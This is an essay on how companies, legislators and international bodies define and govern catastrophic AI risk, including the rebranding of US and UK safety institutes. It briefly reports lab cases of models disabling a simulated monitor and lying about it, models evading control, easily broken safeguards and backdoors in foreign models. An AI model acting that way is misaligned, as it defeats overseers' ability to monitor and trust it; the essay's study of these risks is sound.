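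OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers whether similar models with few safeguards are already available, because its own model would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for any one company, but if they all follow it, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone.

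### How much risk is acceptable?

To define how much risk it will accept, a company has to specify both how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. For example, a company might decide to release a model only if it adds less than a one in 100,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 1,000 people. OpenAI's framework gives a figure for severity but not for probability.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses companies' risk management, looked for such statements in December 2025. They scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. They published all 780 scores, with the passages and reasons behind each one.

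Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could measure. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories. Their measures against loss of control were mostly plans for research.

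Some of this is hard to avoid, because AI companies are trying to estimate the probability of catastrophes that have never happened, without the decades of accident records that airlines and nuclear plants have. Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and acknowledge that scoring takes judgement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published new documents since.

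Still, inexperience can't fully explain the low scores. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could copy other industries by appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Companies could also say how many deaths they would regard as catastrophic without having any accident data.

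### Four definitions in law

Legislators have been more willing to set numerical thresholds. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against "critical harms" and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the term "catastrophic risk" and relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

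The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced that definition with one close to California's.

The EU's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the European market and can spread widely. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused.

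| Text | Compute line | Casualties or damage | Covered conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | "Mass casualties", undefined, or at least $500 million in damage (for CBRN weapons, mass casualties only) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited human oversight; other comparably grave harms to public safety and security |
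| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended (takes effect January 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Nearly the same as in SB 53 |
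| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (duties since August 2025) | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption; the Commission can designate other models | None | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; any other systemic risk the developer identifies |

SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 in almost every respect. Its damage threshold is twice as high, and the harm must come from a single incident. It counts only cyberattacks and four named crimes, whereas SB 1047 would have counted any crime in the California Penal Code that involves intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It also drops SB 1047's final clause on other grave harms. Both texts exclude harm from information that people could readily find elsewhere, which puts the idea of marginal risk into law.

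These laws have left some companies with two definitions of the worst harm. OpenAI's own framework sets the threshold at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the document it wrote for regulators sets it at more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The second definition is still narrower than the one in California's SB 53, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. Anthropic likewise keeps its plain-language definition and handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document.

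### Three invented incidents

The definitions mainly determine which risks developers should plan for, but they can also be applied to harm that has already happened. The three incidents below are invented, and each involves a model large enough for the laws to cover.

**An attack on hospitals.** A model breaks into the computers of a hospital network. Twelve patients die, and the damage comes to $1.2 billion.

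SB 1047 would have covered this attack because the damage exceeds $500 million and hospitals are critical infrastructure. The bill would have applied whether the model carried out the attack itself or gave a criminal precise instructions.

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the twelve deaths are too few on their own, but 39 serious injuries would bring the total to 51, which is enough. The $1.2 billion would also be enough, but only if it is damage to property or loss of property. Much of the cost of a hospital cyberattack comes from cancelled operations and lost income, which a court might not count. In either case, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight, so the clause on cyberattacks would not apply if a gang chose the targets and directed the model throughout.

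The EU rules cover the attack most easily, because cyber offence is one of the Code's four named risks and there is no minimum number of deaths. The attack falls far short of severe harm in OpenAI's main framework, but the hacking ability behind it might well cross one of the company's thresholds, because OpenAI tests for that ability before anyone gets hurt.

**A biased benefits system.** A government agency uses a model to check welfare claims, and it wrongly cuts off 100,000 people.

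None of the American texts is likely to cover this case. The losses could be large enough to qualify, since slightly more than $10,000 per person would bring the total above $1 billion. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require one of the listed kinds of conduct. The system hasn't helped anyone build a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or escaped anyone's control, and wrongly refusing a claim would not be theft if a human official did it. SB 1047's clause on other grave harms is broader, but it covers only harms to public safety and security.

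The EU definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and the Code gives discrimination as an example of a further risk that developers should consider. But a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models. A simple scoring formula can be just as biased as one of these models, so a developer could reasonably conclude that such bias is not a systemic risk. Another part of the AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits as high-risk, whatever model they run on.

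When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was making critical decisions or operating in a high-risk setting. The requirements in SB 53 do not depend on this either.

**Sixty suicides.** Over a year, 60 people kill themselves after separate conversations in which the same chatbot encouraged them to do so.

The number of deaths exceeds the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the deaths did not arise from a single incident. SB 53 also does not list encouraging suicide, which California treats as a separate crime from murder, among the conduct it covers. A developer could therefore conclude that these deaths fall outside the legal definition of catastrophe, even though 51 deaths from one cyberattack would meet it.

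SB 1047 might have covered these deaths. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and its clause on crimes by a model applied to the whole Penal Code, which includes deliberately encouraging a suicide. It would have been difficult to decide whether 60 deaths in separate places amounted to "mass casualties", a term the bill did not define.

The EU rules probably cover this case indirectly. The Code describes harmful manipulation as targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, which fits private conversations poorly. Under the Code, however, developers should also consider risks to public mental health, and a chatbot that talks to millions of people could spread such a risk widely. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, and a single death that a model directly or indirectly caused can qualify. In California,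 a separate law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

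## Which international reports adopted the frame, and which kept a wider one?

While companies and legislators were setting thresholds for catastrophe, governments were working together to describe the dangers of AI. The 2023 Bletchley summit was followed by summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and after Seoul the agenda moved from catastrophe towards growth and access. But the scientific report that began at Bletchley has become narrower. The Council of Europe and the United Nations started from human rights and development. Of these efforts, only the Council of Europe's treaty can create legal obligations.

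### From Seoul to New Delhi

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit and to say in it when a model's severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

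Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, but most of the others wrote theirs afterwards. The companies' thresholds differ so much partly because the Seoul text named no particular dangers, let each company decide which risks were intolerable, and set no penalty for breaking the promise.

In a separate, more specific statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two severe risks: models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers planned to propose common thresholds in time for the Paris summit. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign this statement.

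Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that governments' "profound national security concerns" had driven the new rules on frontier AI, and that the summits and a network of national safety institutes were there to coordinate them. The Seoul ministers' list fits that description better than anything the later summits produced.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Safety was one of many aims, alongside access for poorer countries, competitive markets, good jobs and a smaller environmental footprint. The statement was not binding, and the summit produced no thresholds.

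Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement. The British government said it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States apparently wanted less international rule-making of any kind, and its vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. A commentary in The Straits Times credited the overall tone mostly to the French hosts, but said American pressure was the main reason talk of risk had been pushed into side discussions.

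India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States as well as China, endorsed a declaration about sharing the benefits of AI. They asked for secure and trustworthy systems, but the declaration's initiatives were all voluntary. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had explained the thinking in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion and to institutions that are ready for the technology. He also called for fair access to computing power and data.

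### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern AI, has chaired the work from the start. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from the research institute he founded, compares the project to the UN's climate panel. He led 96 experts on the first full edition, published in January 2025, with nominations from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

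No government signs the report. Bengio and colleagues explain that, for the 2026 edition, 29 countries and the same three organisations each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but the writing team decided what to include. China nominated a member, but the United States, which had backed the 2025 edition, declined to support this one. The writing team recommends no policies and warns that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe, or that governments need to act on it.

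Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They use "systemic risks" to mean the effects of widespread AI use on society and the economy, which is not how the EU's AI Act uses the term. The quality of the evidence varies greatly within each category.

Among malicious uses, the best-documented harm comes from fake content. Criminals clone voices to trick people into sending money, and others make sexual images of people without their consent. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made such images of them. Nobody knows the full scale, partly because victims are often too embarrassed or afraid to report it.

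The evidence on manipulation comes mostly from experiments. In one, people who discussed trivia questions with an AI system changed their beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for people who discussed them with another human. Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues found documented cases of AI being used to manipulate people, but no widespread use. They had good evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but could not tell how much AI had increased the number of attacks. Better detection could account for some of the rise.

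Most of the evidence on biological and chemical weapons concerns the knowledge models can provide. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. The few studies of whether models help novices do the work had mixed results, and researchers who test this directly risk breaking weapons treaties and national security laws. Novices would also still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials.

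Among malfunctions, Bengio and colleagues distinguish everyday unreliability from loss of control. Unreliable systems have invented legal precedents and contributed to medical misdiagnoses. Loss of control was still hypothetical when they wrote, and experts disagreed about whether it could happen, although some thought it could end in human extinction. Models had shown simple versions of the relevant behaviour in laboratories, such as switching off a simulated monitoring system and then lying about it. The report's evidence ends in December 2025, months before the Hugging Face break-in, so some of these judgements are already out of date.

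The systemic risks are to jobs and personal autonomy. Around 60% of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that AI could affect, but national studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment. Several other studies found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. In one study, clinicians who had worked with AI for three months became about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. Research on AI companions, which have tens of millions of users, is at an early stage and has mixed results.

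The report has a full section on jobs and another on autonomy. Like the sections on cyberattacks and weapons, they cover gaps in the evidence, possible remedies and the choices facing governments. The report's scope is therefore wider than catastrophes, though half of its eight sections on risk concern malicious use.

The 2025 edition was broader, also covering bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. None of these has its own risk section in the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because careful analysis is most useful where the science is least certain. They also wanted to complement other assessments, including one by a new UN panel.

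This division of work is sensible, but a focus on frontier AI doesn't fully explain which topics the 2026 edition kept and which it dropped. It still covers fake sexual images, although many of the tools for making them are free or cheap and require no expertise. The most advanced models can be biased too, but the report dropped bias. The 2026 edition is therefore closer to the public-safety frame than the previous one, even with its sections on jobs and autonomy.

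### Rights and development

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention is meant to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no compute threshold or minimum number of deaths. Countries that ratify it must assess and reduce the risks AI systems pose to these values, and give people ways to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights.

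The convention would cover the hypothetical benefits system from the previous section because a public authority runs it, whether the authority used a frontier model or a simple formula. The convention is much weaker on companies acting on their own behalf, since each country can either apply the convention's obligations to them directly or take other suitable measures. It also excludes national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security.

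The UN has usually approached AI through development. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States proposed one on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China proposed the other, on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. In 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

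The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presented the panel's first findings in July 2026. According to Mila, the panel has 40 members from 37 countries. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel makes no recommendations and can't require anything of governments, but UN secretary-general António Guterres urged them to act. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said at the launch (UN News, 2026).

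The panel found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that most assurances of safety depend on developers' goodwill. But it gives as much attention to children's rights, disinformation, discrimination and the concentration of wealth. It also notes that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, and that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of how to govern AI.

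What counts as an AI safety problem can be different in a poorer country. The United Nations panel cites evidence that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards designed for American users may also miss a scam that uses an East African mobile-money service. People in some countries could therefore be less protected than others when using the same model.

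The two perspectives can also lead to opposite conclusions about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government that uses one can keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign company can cut off its access. But the developer can't identify or stop people who misuse the model, and users can remove its safeguards. The panel expects national-security concerns to limit access to the most powerful models. It notes that wider access to computing power would make poorer countries less vulnerable to suppliers who threaten to cut them off.

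The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva a few days after the panel's report came out. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members. Its four themes were opportunities, the divide between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

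In the consultations before the Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first. Most of the other groups ranked safety first. Most UN members do not build frontier models, and their governments may reasonably worry more about being left out than about what the models might do.

### Agreement between rivals

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished, argues that the major powers are coming to agree on four dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators can't control. It cites laws and frameworks in several countries, similar compute thresholds of about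 10^26 operations in South Korea and China, and a growing expectation that developers should test models before release. It also cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the United Arab Emirates framework comes from the company G42 and one of the Chinese examples comes from a laboratory in Shanghai. Neither shows what a government has agreed to. Governments can also name the same danger without trusting each other enough to act on it together. GCSP's article acknowledges that India and much of the Global South are more concerned with who gets access to frontier models.

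*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a Chinese-led report published in November 2026, shows how far agreement extends. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of China's annual internet conference in Wuzhen, issued it through its AI committee, and it does not represent any government's position. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Cambridge, led the project. Contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and several European organisations, but everyone in the writing group belonged to a Chinese institution or to the Conference.

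Qiao and colleagues identify five areas of risk: crime and other misuse, false information, failures of critical systems, slow changes to society, and catastrophe. They consider the first three the most pressing because these already cause substantial harm. The slow changes include effects on jobs and education. In one experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, those who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers scored about 17% lower in a later exam than those who had not used AI.

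They match the response to how urgent a problem is and how bad it could get. Fraud spreads fast, so platforms and institutions should share reports and contain it quickly. Effects on jobs and schools build up slowly, so they need long-term monitoring. If the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous abilities before release and keep a way to shut the system down. This is a good way to take slow social harms seriously without treating them as emergencies.

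Qiao and colleagues go further than any of the summit statements on superintelligence, which they define as AI that matches or substantially exceeds the best human performance across important domains. They see no rigorous scientific guarantee that people could control it, and they want developers to approach research that could lead to it cautiously until adequate safety is established.

The report also treats threats to "social order" and disruption of "social governance" as safety problems. One of its examples, deepfakes of election candidates, would worry most governments. But officials in a country with extensive censorship could apply the same categories to legitimate dissent.

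Qiao and colleagues call military AI an important part of the subject but leave it out "in keeping with" the report's research focus on large-scale civilian use, and give no further reason. The UN panel's report also omits military uses, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. Rival governments probably find it easier to discuss criminals and faulty systems than their own armed forces.

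China's diplomacy emphasizes development more than danger. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed to help countries work together on innovation. Tanner and colleagues report that no Western country and few African countries signed, and that participants in a policy dialogue described it as more of an optics exercise than a clear commitment. A month earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement promoting AI for economic growth. Both powers evidently think other countries are more interested in AI's benefits than in its risks.

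None of the texts that governments endorsed together treats AI mainly as a national-security issue, probably because a government is unlikely to sign a statement that treats that government as an enemy.

| Document | Who backed or wrote it | What it requires | Main frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Voluntary safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk | Public safety |
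| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Nothing binding; a plan to propose common thresholds | Mixed: public safety and national security |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Independent experts, with nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | Nothing | Mixed |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Independent experts, with nominees from 29 countries and the same organisations, without the United States | Nothing | Mixed, but closer to public safety |
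| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, without Britain or the United States | Nothing binding | Development |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary initiatives | Development |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | Binding on countries that ratify it | Rights |
| UN General Assembly resolutions, 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Nothing binding | Development |
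| UN scientific panel's preliminary report, 2026 | 40 independent experts | Nothing | Mixed: rights, development and public safety |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Forum for all 193 UN members | Discussion only | Mixed: rights, development and public safety |
| GCSP article, 2026 | Opinion article | Nothing | National security |
| *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, 2026 | World Internet Conference, with a mainly Chinese group of experts | Nothing | Mixed, but closer to public safety |

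## Why did "safety" give way to "security" in 2024 and 2025?

Governments have been more willing to treat AI as a national-security matter in their own policies than in the texts they sign together. Between October 2024 and July 2025, the United States and Britain gave defence and intelligence agencies a larger role in testing AI models. They also removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes and dropped bias from the institutes' assigned work. President Trump's return to office explains much of this, but the move towards security began under Biden.

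### Biden's memorandum

Biden's 2023 executive order had called for a separate plan for AI in defence and intelligence, which his administration issued on 24 October 2024 as the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Biden made the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's main contact with AI developers and asked the institute to lead voluntary tests of frontier models before release. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" and, where appropriate, civil rights, including discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression.

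The classified work went to other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much models could help with cyberattacks. The Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, took on nuclear and radiological risks. Both had to share their results with the institute, as far as classification rules allowed.

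Civil rights were already secondary. The institute's first assignment was to test at least two models within 180 days, and only for abilities that "might pose a threat to national security".

In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Its first members included the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The listed subjects ranged from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities and did not include bias. Much of the institute's work was therefore about security while it still had "safety" in its name.

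### Two new names

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Developers no longer had to give the government safety data about their largest models, but the AI Safety Institute stayed open.

In his *Remarks* to the Paris summit on 11 February, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He told the other leaders that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He criticised EU rules for policing "so-called misinformation" and promised to keep American AI free from "ideological bias". But he also raised security concerns, accusing authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armies and spy agencies, and said his administration would block them (transcribed in Grabien's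 *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said it would study cyberattacks, the help AI could give with chemical and biological weapons, and "how AI could undermine human control". He said its staff were "not looking into freedom of speech" and "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He called loss of control over advanced AI potentially catastrophic, so the British idea of security still included it.

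The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, repeated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also introduced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. But Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change".

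The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American and rival AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in foreign ones, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

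Carvao (2025) reasonably found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", then said in the next sentence that their systems would have to meet "our national security standards".

In July, the White House expanded CAISI's role through *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which calls in a section heading for the government to be "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was to run these evaluations with developers, work with the security agencies to check rivals' AI for backdoors, and help American companies protect their technology from theft. The plan also directed NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or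 use AI.

| Institute | Weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control | Bias and civil rights | Foreign AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not singled out |
| UK AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Yes, plus fraud and child sexual abuse | Yes | Ruled out | Tests models "wherever they come from" |
| US AI Safety Institute, October 2024 | Yes | Yes, as "system autonomy" | Where appropriate | Not singled out |
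| CAISI, June 2025 | Yes | Not named | Not named | Yes, including backdoors and foreign influence |

### Politics, institutions or danger?

One explanation is that "safety" had become a partisan word. Since 2023, official lists of AI risks had included bias and misinformation alongside bioweapons, and American conservatives associated efforts against misinformation with government control of speech. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance for rejecting "speech-limiting" regulation. Cybersecurity Dive described the deletions from NIST's guide as a nod to right-wing criticism of AI safety work.

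Lutnick's accusation of censorship doesn't fit the American institute well, because its tests were voluntary and Biden had listed freedom of expression among the rights it should protect. The accusation is still the best explanation for why civil rights disappeared from the institute's tasks.

It may also explain why Kyle, a Labour minister, brought up freedom of speech. The British institute's founding aims did not include policing what people say. Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. But he spoke three days after Vance, in the same week that Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and he probably wanted to reassure Washington.

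Biden's memorandum and the TRAINS taskforce came before Trump's return, so American party politics can't explain them. A better explanation is who was able to do the testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) had already argued that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because these need "very sensitive knowledge". A university can test whether a chatbot is sexist, but only someone who already knows a nuclear weapons secret can tell whether the chatbot has worked it out.

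Security agencies could also supply staff and laboratories. The British institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024, far too few to cover chemistry, biology and hacking on their own. Security law also gave governments some of their few powers over AI developers. Biden had needed the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their models, and after Trump revoked the order, both institutes relied on voluntary cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the British institute still can't compel companies to share their models. Classified expertise gives it something to offer them in return for access.

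These advantages explain why the institutes did more security work, but not why either had to stop looking at bias, since the British institute had done both.

The remaining explanation is that models had become more dangerous. Kyle said there had been a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the abilities that matter most to national security, and that in 2024 models had first performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. The institute had earlier found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

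Exam questions test knowledge, which is only part of what somebody needs to make a weapon. When the AI Safety Institute (2024) compared models with web search, the two often gave users about the same level of information. Models sometimes helped more by coaching people through a problem, but they were wrong often enough that they might set a novice back. Kyle's other main finding was that people could get around the safeguards of every model tested. The institute had already reported a year earlier that it broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts.

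AI had become more capable, which gave both governments a good reason to expand security testing, but not to drop their work on bias. In the institute's own tests, newer image generators made better pictures but kept the old stereotypes, and some still answered a request for "a poor white person" with mostly non-white faces. Neither Vance nor Lutnick justified the change by saying that AI had become more dangerous. Security testing grew under Biden and survived under Trump because of the growing danger and the agencies' expertise, but the new names and most of what the institutes lost were the result of politics.

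### The case for a security focus

Some people thought the narrower focus was an improvement. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argued for it in *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review. He wanted regulators to concentrate on cases where AI lets people do things that were previously impossible, or possible only for a few well-funded groups. His examples include people with little scientific training designing pathogens, and software that finds and attacks weak points in infrastructure without human guidance.

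Frazier thinks deepfakes and discrimination are mostly familiar problems that existing law can handle with modest changes. He would leave "boring AI", such as tutoring programs and appointment schedulers, to consumer-protection and anti-discrimination law. Broad AI rules cost small firms proportionately more because large firms already have compliance departments.

He also thought security would win political support more easily, because both American parties want to protect the country from new threats and rules aimed at a few dangerous abilities leave most businesses alone. Later events support him. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the Action Plan's attention to national-security risks and said that preparing for them should be a bipartisan priority. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,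 MacKenzie presented CAISI as continuing the old institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. TRAINS, founded under Biden, had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. In Britain, a Labour government kept an institute that the Conservatives had created.

However, Frazier's test doesn't select only security risks. He acknowledges that privacy may pass it, because AI can infer from people's shopping that they are pregnant, or from their language that they are depressed, even if they have never shared this. The British institute's plans for 2023 included privacy harms, but Kyle's description of its work in 2025 did not. If a government aims to study what is new about AI, it has to look at some harms that fall outside national security.

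### What the British critics objected to

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, accepted that governments must deal with national-security risks, but its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, objected to what they were leaving out. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him as "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He said the government had previously promised to tackle such harms through that institute, and it was unclear who would do so now. He also mentioned AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment.

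Birtwistle also made a practical argument in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring bias could turn the public against AI. That would undermine Kyle's own aim for the institute, which was to build confidence in AI so that more people would use it.

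Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was more worried about transparency. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards* quotes the charity's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, calling the change a "disappointing downgrade". He argued that if the government lost interest in what data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would decide that by themselves. The institute's 2023 plans had suggested developing ways to check training data for bias, so the government had at least considered this kind of scrutiny.

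Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, took the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that it would turn to military uses of AI. She welcomed the possibility that it would examine these uses, because frontier models can be hacked and can leak sensitive training data to an enemy. But she feared that it would examine them superficially and approve systems "under the banner of security" before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

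This may be the hardest objection to answer. The press release that announced the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. The institute depends on companies' goodwill to see their models, so it has a reason not to upset them, whatever it is called. But that goodwill has also been useful, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

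### Had the British institute always been about security?

Kyle answered the critics by saying that little had changed. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or bias. His department went further, telling UKTN that these had "never been priorities".

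The department was wrong about bias, which was part of the 2023 plan. The plan lists four priorities for testing: abilities that could help people do harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The section on society includes "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government likewise promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

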